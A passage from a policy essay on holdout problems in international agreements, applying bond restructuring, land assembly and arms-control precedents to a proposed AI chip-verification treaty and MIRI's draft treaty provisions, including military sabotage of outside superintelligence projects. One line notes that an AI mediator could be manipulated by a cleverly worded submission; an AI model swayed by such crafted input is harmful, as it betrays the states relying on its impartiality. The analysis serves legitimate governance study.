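Drafters could describe the required parties instead of naming them. An AI treaty might take effect once its members held 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, with the shares recalculated every year. Kyoto's clause never updated its shares, so Russia's share still reflected the old Soviet economy.

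An agreement can also let each state waive the requirement that everyone join. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, required every state in the region to ratify before it took effect, but any state could waive that condition for itself. The treaty took effect in 1969 among the states that had done so. Cuba, the last to ratify, didn't join until 2002, but its delay couldn't block the treaty for states that had waived the condition. A state that waives the condition loses some protection, though, because it accepts limits that some of its neighbors haven't accepted. That was tolerable in a region where no state had nuclear weapons, but it would be much harder for two states racing to build the same technology.

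### Requiring fewer signatures

Most environmental treaties take effect once a minimum number of states have ratified them. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, ask why states accept such a rule when some of them don't plan to sign. In their model, states first choose the minimum, then decide whether to join, and then decide how much to do. Some states join and others don't, and the minimum sustains the treaty.

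Suppose each of ten countries can cut its pollution at a cost of 4 to itself, which brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten. A country that cuts alone loses 3, so none does. Now suppose a treaty takes effect only with seven members. If six have signed, the seventh can refuse and get nothing, or sign and get 7 − 4 = 3, so it signs. The three outsiders get 7 each without cutting. They have reason to support the rule, because without it they would get nothing.

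The rule stops free riding among the seven by making each of them necessary, which also gives each one holdout power. That power is limited because three other countries could replace a member that asked for too much. Miettinen and Vanberg's result on dropping the last required consent suggests that even a little flexibility of this kind can remove most of the delay.

The slack can reduce the ten countries' total gain, from 60 if all of them join to 42 if only seven do. Each country would also rather be one of the three outsiders than one of the seven members, so countries may still wait, now hoping that others will fill the places.

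A lower threshold can weaken individual holdouts and still leave the group without an agreement. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports experiments in which the players themselves set the minimum number of participants. The rule was highly effective when the best outcome needed everyone. When it needed only some of the players, they often deliberately blocked coalitions that would have been profitable, perhaps because they thought it unfair that others would benefit for free.

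The last state's holdout power also depends heavily on which signatures can replace which. Kominers and Weyl compare several patterns of substitution in *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements*, while discussing how a regulator could buy back radio frequencies. The table applies their reasoning to fifteen states, each with an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing.

| What the agreement needs | Chance of success |
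|---|---|
| All fifteen states | 4% |
| Any ten of the fifteen | 94% |
| At least one state from each of five groups of three | 96% |
| Every state in any one of three groups of five | 70% |

Kominers and Weyl show that as the groups grow in size and number, every group almost certainly has at least one willing member, but it becomes almost impossible to win over everyone in any single group. With three groups of twenty, the chance in the last row would be only 3 percent.

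Controlling the supply of AI chips fits the last row, because a coalition needs every supplier of at least one essential input. This is fairly easy today because some inputs have very few suppliers, and one comes from a single Dutch firm, but each new supplier makes it harder.

A threshold lets a treaty take effect without every state, but a state that stays out may still be able to defeat its purpose, as one could with polio eradication. An AI treaty might take effect once its members hold 90 percent of advanced chips, yet a state with the other 10 percent could have enough for a banned training run. Drafters could also require that no outsider have enough chips for such a run, but then any outsider that did could again keep the treaty from taking effect.

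### What happened when bondholders lost their veto

The best data on replacing unanimity come from government debt. No bankruptcy court can reduce what a country owes, so a government that can't pay asks its bondholders to exchange their bonds for new ones worth less. A bondholder who refuses may be able to sue for full payment, and the government is more likely to be able to pay him because the others accepted less.

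A *collective action clause* lets a large majority of bondholders, often 75 percent, accept an offer on behalf of all of them. *Restructuring sovereign bonds* (Fang, Schumacher and Trebesch, 2020) covers 418 bonds in 23 restructurings between 1994 and 2015. Within the same restructuring, bonds with a clause ended with a share of holdouts 10 to 20 percentage points lower than bonds without one. The clauses made no clear difference to how many bondholders accepted before the vote, so they seem to work by binding those who refuse rather than by persuading more to agree.

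Greece's 2012 debt restructuring shows why it matters whether bondholders vote together or bond by bond. Parliament added a clause to government bonds issued under Greek law that let a two-thirds majority across all of them bind every holder. Holders of 82.5 percent accepted voluntarily, and the vote bound the rest. Holders of foreign-law bonds voted separately on each bond, so investors could buy just enough of one to block its vote. More than half of the foreign-law bonds with majority clauses missed their thresholds. After the votes, holdouts still held 29 percent of the foreign-law debt.

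Blocking a deal on a small bond takes less money than blocking one on a large bond. Where holders of 75 percent of a bond must agree, an investor can block the deal by holding slightly more than a quarter of it, which is about $125 million of a $500 million issue but $1.25 billion of a $5 billion one. Fang and colleagues simulated different clauses for Argentina, Uruguay and Greece and found that only a single vote across all bonds would have brought in every bondholder.

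Governments have since adopted stronger clauses that count votes across several bonds. The International Monetary Fund's *A Stocktaking of the Current International Architecture for Resolving Sovereign Debt* (2025) covers restructurings from June 2020 to 2025, when eight countries renegotiated with private creditors. It reports very high participation among bondholders and only one case of a holdout.

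This is encouraging, but the contrast with the earlier period is smaller than it looks, because most of the older restructurings also had participation above 90 percent. Eight countries are also a small sample. The recent cases took longer, partly because governments had to deal with official and private lenders in sequence. Bank loans, which mostly lack majority clauses, remained difficult to restructure.

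Economists disagree about the theory too. Fang and colleagues cite one model in which the clauses increase the reward for suing alone, and another in which they prolong delays because each creditor leaves the negotiating to the others.

Treaty drafters can also learn from their data that creditors refused more often when they were asked to give up more than others in the same restructuring. When one bond's holders lost 25 percentage points more of its value than another's, its holdout rate was about 9 points higher. The average loss across a whole restructuring was a much weaker predictor of holdouts. The data don't show whether the refusals were honest or strategic, because a larger loss also makes holding out more profitable.

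A treaty threshold is weaker than a collective action clause because it lets willing states go ahead without binding the others. A closer parallel is a rule for changing a treaty that states have already joined. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, lets a two-thirds majority tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds members that voted against it. An AI treaty could use the same rule to lower its computing limit or change how often inspectors visit. Greece's experience suggests counting all the votes together, because if chip suppliers, data center hosts and leading developers each had to approve a change separately, a few states in the smallest group could block it.

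Members would have to risk being outvoted on matters that affect their security. Some would refuse to join, and others would insist on a right to withdraw, which would restore some of their leverage.

### Fixing the shares in advance

Thresholds limit who can block a deal. Another approach is to leave the parties nothing to bargain over. Kominers and Weyl propose setting each seller's share of the price of a combined property before the sale, in proportion to the best available estimate of what that seller's part is worth, so that no seller can gain a larger share by waiting. A seller can still oppose the sale, but if that opposition changes the outcome, the seller must pay a tax equal to what the others lose.

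Suppose a buyer offers 100 for three plots, and the fixed shares give the owners 40, 30 and 30. The plots are worth 30, 25 and 35 to them, or 90 in total, so the sale is worthwhile. The third owner would lose 5 from the sale, but stopping it would deprive the other two of gains of 10 and 5, so he would owe a tax of 15. Since the tax is more than his loss, he lets the sale go through. If his plot were worth 50 to him, he would lose 20 from the sale and would pay the 15 to stop it. That would be the right result, since the plots would then be worth 105 to their owners, more than the buyer's offer.

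The tax separates strategic holdouts from honest ones by what they are willing to pay. A strategic holdout can't raise his price by exaggerating, and he risks paying to stop a sale he wanted. An honest holdout can still block a sale that would do more harm than good, though it costs him something. The proposal protects the owners as a group without giving any one of them a free veto.

The tax has practical weaknesses too. Owners who collude can manipulate the reports it is based on. Someone outside the group has to collect the money, and returning it to the owners can give them new reasons to misreport. States have no authority above them to collect such a tax, and it is hard to imagine a government paying a fine for declining a treaty.

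The fixed shares could be useful even without the tax. Before anyone signed an AI verification treaty, negotiators could adopt a formula for dividing its benefits, such as giving each state access to chips in proportion to the computing power it places under inspection. A state that signed last would get only its share under the formula.

They would also need a reason to stick to the formula when the last state asked for an exception. For this, debt negotiators use *most-favored-creditor clauses*, which entitle a creditor to any better terms the debtor later gives to others. The IMF reports growing use of contract terms that include them. Suppose nine states have joined a treaty with such a clause, and the tenth asks the main chip exporter for an extra 1,000 chips. If the exporter agreed, it would have to give all ten states 1,000 more chips, or 10,000 in total, so it can credibly refuse.

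The clause also makes it expensive to help an honest holdout, such as a poor state that might need more money than the others to prepare its data centers for inspection. An exception for verified costs would allow the extra money, but every holdout would then try to describe its demand as a cost.

### Paying for consent and taxing refusal

In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a way to reward early consent, as he recounts in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026). Under a *refund bonus*, everyone who agrees to a deal is paid if it fails because too few others agreed.

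Suppose three owners would each gain 10 if they all sold, and nothing otherwise. An owner who expects someone else to refuse has no reason to accept, so all three may refuse because each expects the others to. Now suppose the buyer promises that if the sale falls through, anyone who accepted will get 2. Accepting brings either 10 or 2, and refusing brings nothing, so everyone accepts and the buyer never pays the 2.

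Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas tested the idea on a harder version of the problem, in which an owner who stayed out could earn more than one who sold. The bonus can't make accepting the best choice in every case there, but it rules out the outcome in which everybody refuses. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised sales by 35 percent, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground*. Limiting the bonus to early contributors may help too. *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding*, an earlier experiment by the same researchers, found that this was very effective at getting people to commit early.

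A group of wealthy states could promise that, if an AI treaty hasn't taken effect by a certain date, they will reimburse early signatories for preparing their data centers. This would cover some of what a state risks by signing early, but not the loss of its lead in AI, which is probably what the leading states fear most.

A refund bonus can also give the last party more leverage if parties sign one at a time in public. Suppose the sponsors have promised 2 to each of two states that have already signed. If the third refuses, the sponsors owe 4, so they would pay up to 4 more for its signature than they would without the bonus. To avoid this, states would have to submit their decisions at the same time.

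Another approach is to tax refusal. DeSantis and colleagues tested two such taxes on groups of one buyer and four sellers. Each seller had a plot worth between $100,000 and $150,000 to him in experimental money, and only he knew the exact value. The buyer had up to five rounds to acquire all four plots and lost 5 percent of his earnings with each extra round. He had to pay for any plot whose owner had accepted, even if he failed to get the rest, but he could resell it for $100,000.

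In the ordinary version, a seller who kept his plot paid a tax of $10,000, or 10 percent of its official value. Under the first experimental tax, the highest offer he had refused became the official value, so someone who turned down $135,000 would pay $13,500. Under the second, each seller named a price at which he had to sell, and his tax generally rose with that price. A computer replaced the buyer and bought the plots whenever the four prices totaled less than the site was worth.

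| | Ordinary tax | Tax on refused offers | Tax on declared price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthwhile deals completed | 50% | 79% | 83% |
| Sellers who held out | 48% | 52% | 94% |
| Share of available gains achieved | 41% | 50% | 92% |

The tax on refused offers didn't make holdouts any rarer, but it made them more moderate. On average, the best offer a holdout refused was about $54,000 above his own value under the ordinary tax and about $26,000 above it under the new one. Buyers also abandoned fewer worthwhile deals early, 4 percent under the new tax compared with 25 percent under the ordinary one. The penalty for refusing was only a few thousand dollars, which is too little to explain changes this large.

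Most of the additional deals were small. Among the more valuable half of the worthwhile deals, buyers succeeded two thirds of the time with or without the tax on refused offers, and the increase in total gains was not statistically significant. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to apply the idea to a treaty, where the stakes would be high.

The tax on declared prices achieved much more. Nearly all sellers still overstated their values, but usually by too little to prevent a worthwhile sale. Each negotiation also had only one round, and avoiding losses from delay accounts for almost half of the improvement over ordinary bargaining. Requiring everyone to name their terms once, at the same time, might therefore achieve a good part of that improvement without a tax.

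No government can tax another for refusing to sign, but states could create a preparatory body with membership fees and agree in advance to raise the fee of any member that turned down a fair offer. Somebody would have to decide which offers counted as fair. A policy brief by Winn, McCarter and DeSantis (2018), also titled *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain*, suggests limiting who can make such offers, in the strictest case to the government alone. In a treaty, the preparatory body's council could have that role. But honest holdouts would also pay the higher fee, and a state that expected to refuse could stay out of the body.

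Rewards that shrink the longer a party waits to join are more realistic, provided the other parties will withhold them from a latecomer. They may not withhold money or chips if they still need its signature. They have more reason to withhold a permanent council seat reserved for the first five members, because adding another seat would reduce their own power.

### AI systems as mediators and delegates

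Negotiators could also exchange offers through an AI mediator. Each state would confidentially submit the least it would accept, and the mediator would announce only whether a deal existed and on what terms. If it found no deal, it would delete the submissions, and the states would learn little about one another. Secure hardware could let the states check which program was running and prevent the machine's owner from reading their submissions.

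This would reduce the exposure that comes from the talks. It could also hide the order of agreement. If the mediator announced nothing until every state had consented, no state could find out that it was the last and demand more. A required party could still refuse, but it wouldn't know whether the others were already committed.

The other possible benefit is speed. A treaty with six open issues and five possible settlements for each would have 15,625 possible packages. One state might care most about protecting military sites, and another about how soon it could buy chips. A mediator that knew their priorities could find packages that both preferred to anything their diplomats had considered. This would increase the surplus, so the states would have more to lose if the talks failed.

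A mediator can't remove a state's incentive to lie to it. Suppose one state needs a payment of at least 2 to accept inspections. The most the other side would pay is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 10, and the other side reports it honestly. If that maximum is at least what the first state says it needs, the mediator sets the payment halfway between the two figures. If the first state tells the truth, it gets a deal 80 percent of the time and gains 1.6 on average. If it claims to need 4.7, it gets a deal only 53 percent of the time, but its average gain rises to 2.1. Confidentiality might encourage the lie, because nobody would discover it.

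Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem about large groups covers every voluntary procedure that pays for itself, including one run by an AI, so a cleverer program wouldn't solve this problem. Kominers and Weyl trace it to a more general result by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. When it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile and nobody can force it through, any party that influences the price has an incentive to make the deal less likely. A mediator could weaken that incentive, but not remove it, by choosing a different rule for setting the payment.

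A state could also use the mediator to work out the others' limits, by submitting a slightly different demand each day and noting when the answer changed from "no deal" to "deal". To prevent this, the parties would have to restrict the number of attempts and make accepted terms binding, or at least hard to abandon. They would also have to trust that the model was unbiased and that nobody could manipulate it with a cleverly worded submission.

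A party could also program its delegate, the AI system that negotiates for it, never to accept less than a certain share. If the other parties could inspect the program and see that the owner could not change it, the precommitment would be more convincing than any speech to voters. In the three-state treaty, with its surplus of 30, a state whose delegate would accept nothing below 25 could expect the other two to settle for the remaining 5. If two states had delegates that each insisted on 20, there would be no deal, because their demands would exceed the surplus.

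More reliable commitments can also make a prompt deal possible, as in Miettinen and Vanberg's model, so they aren't always harmful. Delegates could also make conditional promises, such as to open a data center if every other delegate's program contained the same promise. Whether delegates helped would depend on what their owners asked them to commit to, so a treaty conference might reasonably require that governments be able to overrule their delegates at any time.

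There is little evidence about how any of this would work between governments. In 2024 Google DeepMind published tests of its Habermas Machine, a language model that drafts statements for a group to endorse. British participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators, but they were discussing political questions with no surplus to divide, so a participant gained nothing by holding out. The computerized buyer in the experiment by DeSantis and colleagues did face sellers who wanted more money, and it never became discouraged or tried to pay too little, but it was following a fixed rule rather than negotiating.

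For an AI verification treaty, the most promising early uses of a mediator are probably narrow. The mediator could compare states' sealed chip declarations with manufacturers' sales records and report only the discrepancies, which would let states test the system before trusting it with their minimum terms. It could also look for package deals on technical matters such as inspection schedules, where a mistake would be easy to correct.

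## Can the others go ahead without the holdout, or force it to join?

Careful drafting can reduce what a holdout gains by waiting, but it can't make a state sign. If a state still refuses, the others can start without it, penalize it for refusing, or try to compel it to join.

### Starting without the holdout

In May 1996 the parties to the CCW, the consensus forum that later took up autonomous weapons, ended a conference without banning anti-personnel mines. More than 40 states already wanted a ban. Canada invited them to meet separately in Ottawa, and in October it challenged all governments to return and sign a ban before the end of 1997.

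The supporters also replaced the consensus rule. According to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998), a two-thirds majority could decide if consensus failed at the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997. Only states that had endorsed a declaration in favor of a comprehensive ban could vote, and the rest could attend as observers.

At the Oslo talks on a mine ban treaty, the United States asked for an exception for Korea, another for weapons that combine different kinds of mine, an optional nine-year delay and two further changes. It offered to sign only if the others accepted the whole package, according to the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank. The others refused. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have blocked the text until it got some of what it wanted. But the Oslo talks allowed a vote, and the United States withdrew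 rather than force one it knew it would lose, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. In December, 121 governments signed the treaty.

The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, came about in the same way. Norway began separate talks after Russia, the United States and others refused to speed up the CCW's work, according to the Arms Control Association's *107 Countries Approve Cluster Munitions Treaty*. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed away. The others adopted a ban in May 2008, and it took effect in August 2010, six months after the thirtieth ratification, according to Riordan's *Convention on Cluster Munitions*.

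The figures in the table come from Landmine Monitor (2025), ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) and Mines Action Canada (2026).

| | Mine ban | Cluster munitions ban |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 162 | 112 |
| Weapons that members have destroyed | Over 55 million mines | 1.49 million munitions, holding 179 million small bombs |
| Outside states that make the weapon or haven't ruled it out | 12 | 18 |
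| Recent use by outside states | Russia, Myanmar, Iran, North Korea | Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran, Thailand |
| Recent use by members | Ukraine | None confirmed |
| Members that have left | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | Lithuania |

The treaties on mines and cluster munitions achieved something without the holdouts, because nobody can lay the mines that members have destroyed. But restraint was easy for some members. Riordan notes that most early members of the cluster munitions treaty had no cluster munitions to give up.

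The bans' effect on countries that haven't joined is harder to establish. Supporters say the bans stigmatize the weapons. Riordan points to the roughly 130 countries that condemned Syria's use of cluster munitions and to investors who sold their stakes in manufacturers. But the United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, before the mine ban existed, so the ban cannot explain that decision. In late 2024, despite any stigma, it announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports that both the United States and Turkey have disclosed plans to send Ukraine cluster munitions.

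A powerful outsider can also lead members to leave. The five states that left the mine ban all border Russia or lie near it, and they cited regional security. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The mine ban didn't need Russia's signature to take effect, but some members' willingness to stay depended on what Russia did.

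### When a partial AI agreement is worth having

A state that clears its mines makes its own land safer even if other states keep theirs. Some kinds of AI restraint work the same way. Suppose ten developers each run an independent 1 percent risk of a serious accident every year. If nine of them pause, the annual chance of at least one accident falls from nearly 10 percent to 1 percent, so the tenth developer's refusal removes only a small part of the benefit.

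In a race to build a single very dangerous system, going ahead without the holdout can increase the risk. Suppose a careful leader would build the system with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and a careless rival six months behind would build it with a 30 percent risk. If only the leader stops, the system arrives six months later with triple the risk. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that partial adoption can have this effect. It also expects outsiders to attract researchers from member states and undercut members' companies, and expects those companies to then lobby against joining.

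The result changes if the rival depends on the leader's chips. Suppose the rival would need eight years without them instead of six months. The leader could then spend seven years on safety research and still finish first, perhaps with a risk of 2 percent. A partial pause is therefore worthwhile if it gives members enough time to reduce the danger and they resume development or bring in the rival before that time runs out.

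A coalition that leaves out China could slow Chinese developers by denying them chips, but it couldn't inspect their data centers. In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that democracies coordinate their regulation, share advanced chips and restrict adversaries' access to them. Ryan (2026) objects in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that verification requires visibility "where the risks actually sit", and not only among states that already trust each other. The coalition's members would have good reason to test their own models and register their own chips, but much less reason to stop developing AI.

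### Making refusal more costly

The Montreal Protocol contains the best-known trade limits on states outside a treaty. From 1990 its members stopped importing the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members. By 1993 they had also stopped exporting these chemicals to non-members and begun to ban imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. These limits kept production from moving to countries outside the treaty and made joining more attractive as membership grew.

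Suppose 20 countries trade with one another, but those that join the protocol stop trading with those that don't. Each lost trading partner costs a country 1, and joining costs another 6 because the country must replace the chemicals. If 5 of the other 19 have joined, a country loses 5 by staying out and 20 by joining (6 for the chemicals and 14 in trade with the outsiders). If 15 have joined, it loses 15 by staying out and only 10 by joining. Joining becomes the better choice once 13 others have done so. It therefore mattered that the protocol started large. It could take effect only after at least 11 states, together accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it.

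Every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. The economist Scott Barrett gives the trade limits much of the credit, and people often cite South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, as a country that joined because of them. But members offered rewards too. Developing countries had ten extra years to cut their use of the chemicals, and in 1990 the members created a fund to pay their costs. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Substitutes for the chemicals were also becoming available, so nobody can say how many countries would have joined because of the trade limits alone.

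A penalty also reduces what a holdout can charge, but only if it hurts the holdout more than it hurts the states imposing it. In the equal-split example, the others gain 10 from an agreement, the holdout gains 2, and the others pay it 4 to sign. If a penalty for refusing would cost the holdout 4, the payment falls to 2. If the penalty would also cost the others 4, they are as eager as the holdout to end it, and the payment returns to 4. Denying chips to an outsider costs the companies that would have sold them, so those companies' governments would bear much of the cost of an AI penalty.

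### What the MIRI drafts would do about outsiders

MIRI's researchers have written two similar drafts, the agreement led by the United States and China and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article VI of the second would normally allow sales of AI chips between members, but not sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. The MIRI team expects non-members' existing chips to wear out or become obsolete. The draft would also ban imports of AI services from non-members, and offer members the use of shared computing clusters and help with their costs.

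Both drafts require members to help with reasonable steps to "dissuade and prevent" the development of superintelligence in outside states, or at least not to obstruct them. If there is credible evidence that any state is working toward superintelligence in breach of the limits, the *Tentative Draft* would allow a member to sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its data centers by military force. Except in emergencies, members would first have to try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any attack would have to be necessary, proportionate and limited to stopping the project.

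A state that left would still be subject to these measures. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Threatening to leave would therefore give it much less leverage than under the usual arms control withdrawal clause.

Denying chips should work best against a state that has few and can't make its own. It would do little against the United States or China, the two states the agreement most needs, because the coalition needs at least one of them, and preferably both, as members to have power over chips. The MIRI team's historical examples, the sanctions on North Korea and the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear program, aren't very reassuring either. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. Delay may be enough to contain a nuclear program, but the team believes that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone.

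The military clause has a legal weakness too. Members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but a state outside the treaty would not have promised this and might retaliate. The draft relies on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about whether that right covers even an imminent attack, and a training run is much further from an armed attack than that.

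### Can anyone compel a state?

Governments can force landowners to sell, but the experiment with forced sales showed that this isn't always efficient. Owners usually receive the market price, which doesn't include what a home means to them. In 2005 the US Supreme Court allowed the city of New London, Connecticut, to take private homes for a redevelopment project. The developers never built the project, and the land lay empty for years.

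No government can legally force another to join a treaty. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. Article 52 makes a treaty void if a state's consent resulted from a threat or use of force that violated the UN Charter. If the members of an AI treaty threatened to bomb a country's data centers unless it signed, its signature would have no legal effect.

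The convention is less strict about economic pressure. At the conference that drafted it, a group of developing countries wanted Article 52 to cover economic and political pressure. Other states resisted, and the conference adopted only a separate declaration condemning such pressure. A state that signs because it would otherwise lose access to chips is therefore probably bound by the agreement.

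The UN Security Council comes closest to being able to force a holdout country to join. It can impose obligations on every UN member, and in 2004 it ordered them all to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. But the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto its decisions, so the Council could compel most of the countries that might host a data center, but not the United States or China, the two leading AI powers.

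### Should a state be free to refuse?

Leaving states the right to refuse can make practical sense when nobody can force them to obey a vote. In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006), the economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli study organizations in this position. An outvoted member complies only if future cooperation is worth more to it than what it would gain by ignoring the decision. Suppose a state would lose 6 by complying, and membership is worth 2 a year. It will comply if it expects ten more useful years, but not if it expects only two. Maggi and Morelli find that when members care too little about the future for majority decisions to hold, unanimity can be the best rule available. A government that expects AI to transform the balance of power within a few years might well put little value on an organization's distant future.

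The right to refuse also stops deals whose losses exceed their gains. Suppose the other states would gain 10 in total from an agreement, and one state would lose 20. If the others threaten a penalty of 25, that state signs to avoid it, and the agreement leaves the states worse off by 10 in total. Pressure can bring in a state that would really lose from the deal as easily as one holding out for better terms, so the holdout's signature is no longer evidence that the deal is worth having.

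Weaker states have the most to fear from this. Under the two-member council proposed by Scher and colleagues, every other state would have to accept American and Chinese decisions or go without chips. Ryan argues that rules gain legitimacy only if those expected to follow them helped shape them. The *Tentative Draft* partly meets this objection, since all members would vote to fill ten of the fifteen seats on its council, and no state would have a veto there.

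The opposing argument is that no state may veto protection from a catastrophe that would kill people everywhere. A state that refuses a treaty and goes on to build a dangerous system exposes everyone else to a risk they never accepted. Respect for consent would seem to protect them too, but only if somebody can stop the project. International law gives this view some support. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held that Canada was responsible for fumes that drifted across the border and damaged land in the United States. It said that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury of this kind to another.

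Defenders of the right to refuse can answer that the tribunal required "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury, and that both governments had agreed to let it decide. Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and under the *Tentative Draft* a single member could attack before the council reviewed that member's evidence. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. A rule against vetoes would also apply unequally, because nobody is likely to bomb data centers in a country with a large nuclear arsenal.

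The best reply is that the world can't wait for the kind of proof available in a pollution case, because the catastrophe would happen first. That is a strong reason to act on less evidence, but a weaker one for letting each government judge the evidence for itself. An independent panel could at least rule on the evidence before any attack that wasn't urgent. Withholding chips needs less justification than force because it kills nobody and members can reverse it if they turn out to be wrong.

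The Montreal Protocol suggests a way to let a state refuse to join without accepting the danger. Its members could exempt an outside state from the trade restrictions if that state showed that it met the treaty's requirements. Taiwan, which couldn't join, cut its use of ozone-depleting chemicals to avoid the restrictions. The MIRI drafts reserve supervised chips for members, but an AI treaty could instead supply them to any state that accepted the same limits and inspections. A government that objected to the council, or that China wouldn't allow to sign, could then stay outside the treaty without being free to build what it forbids.
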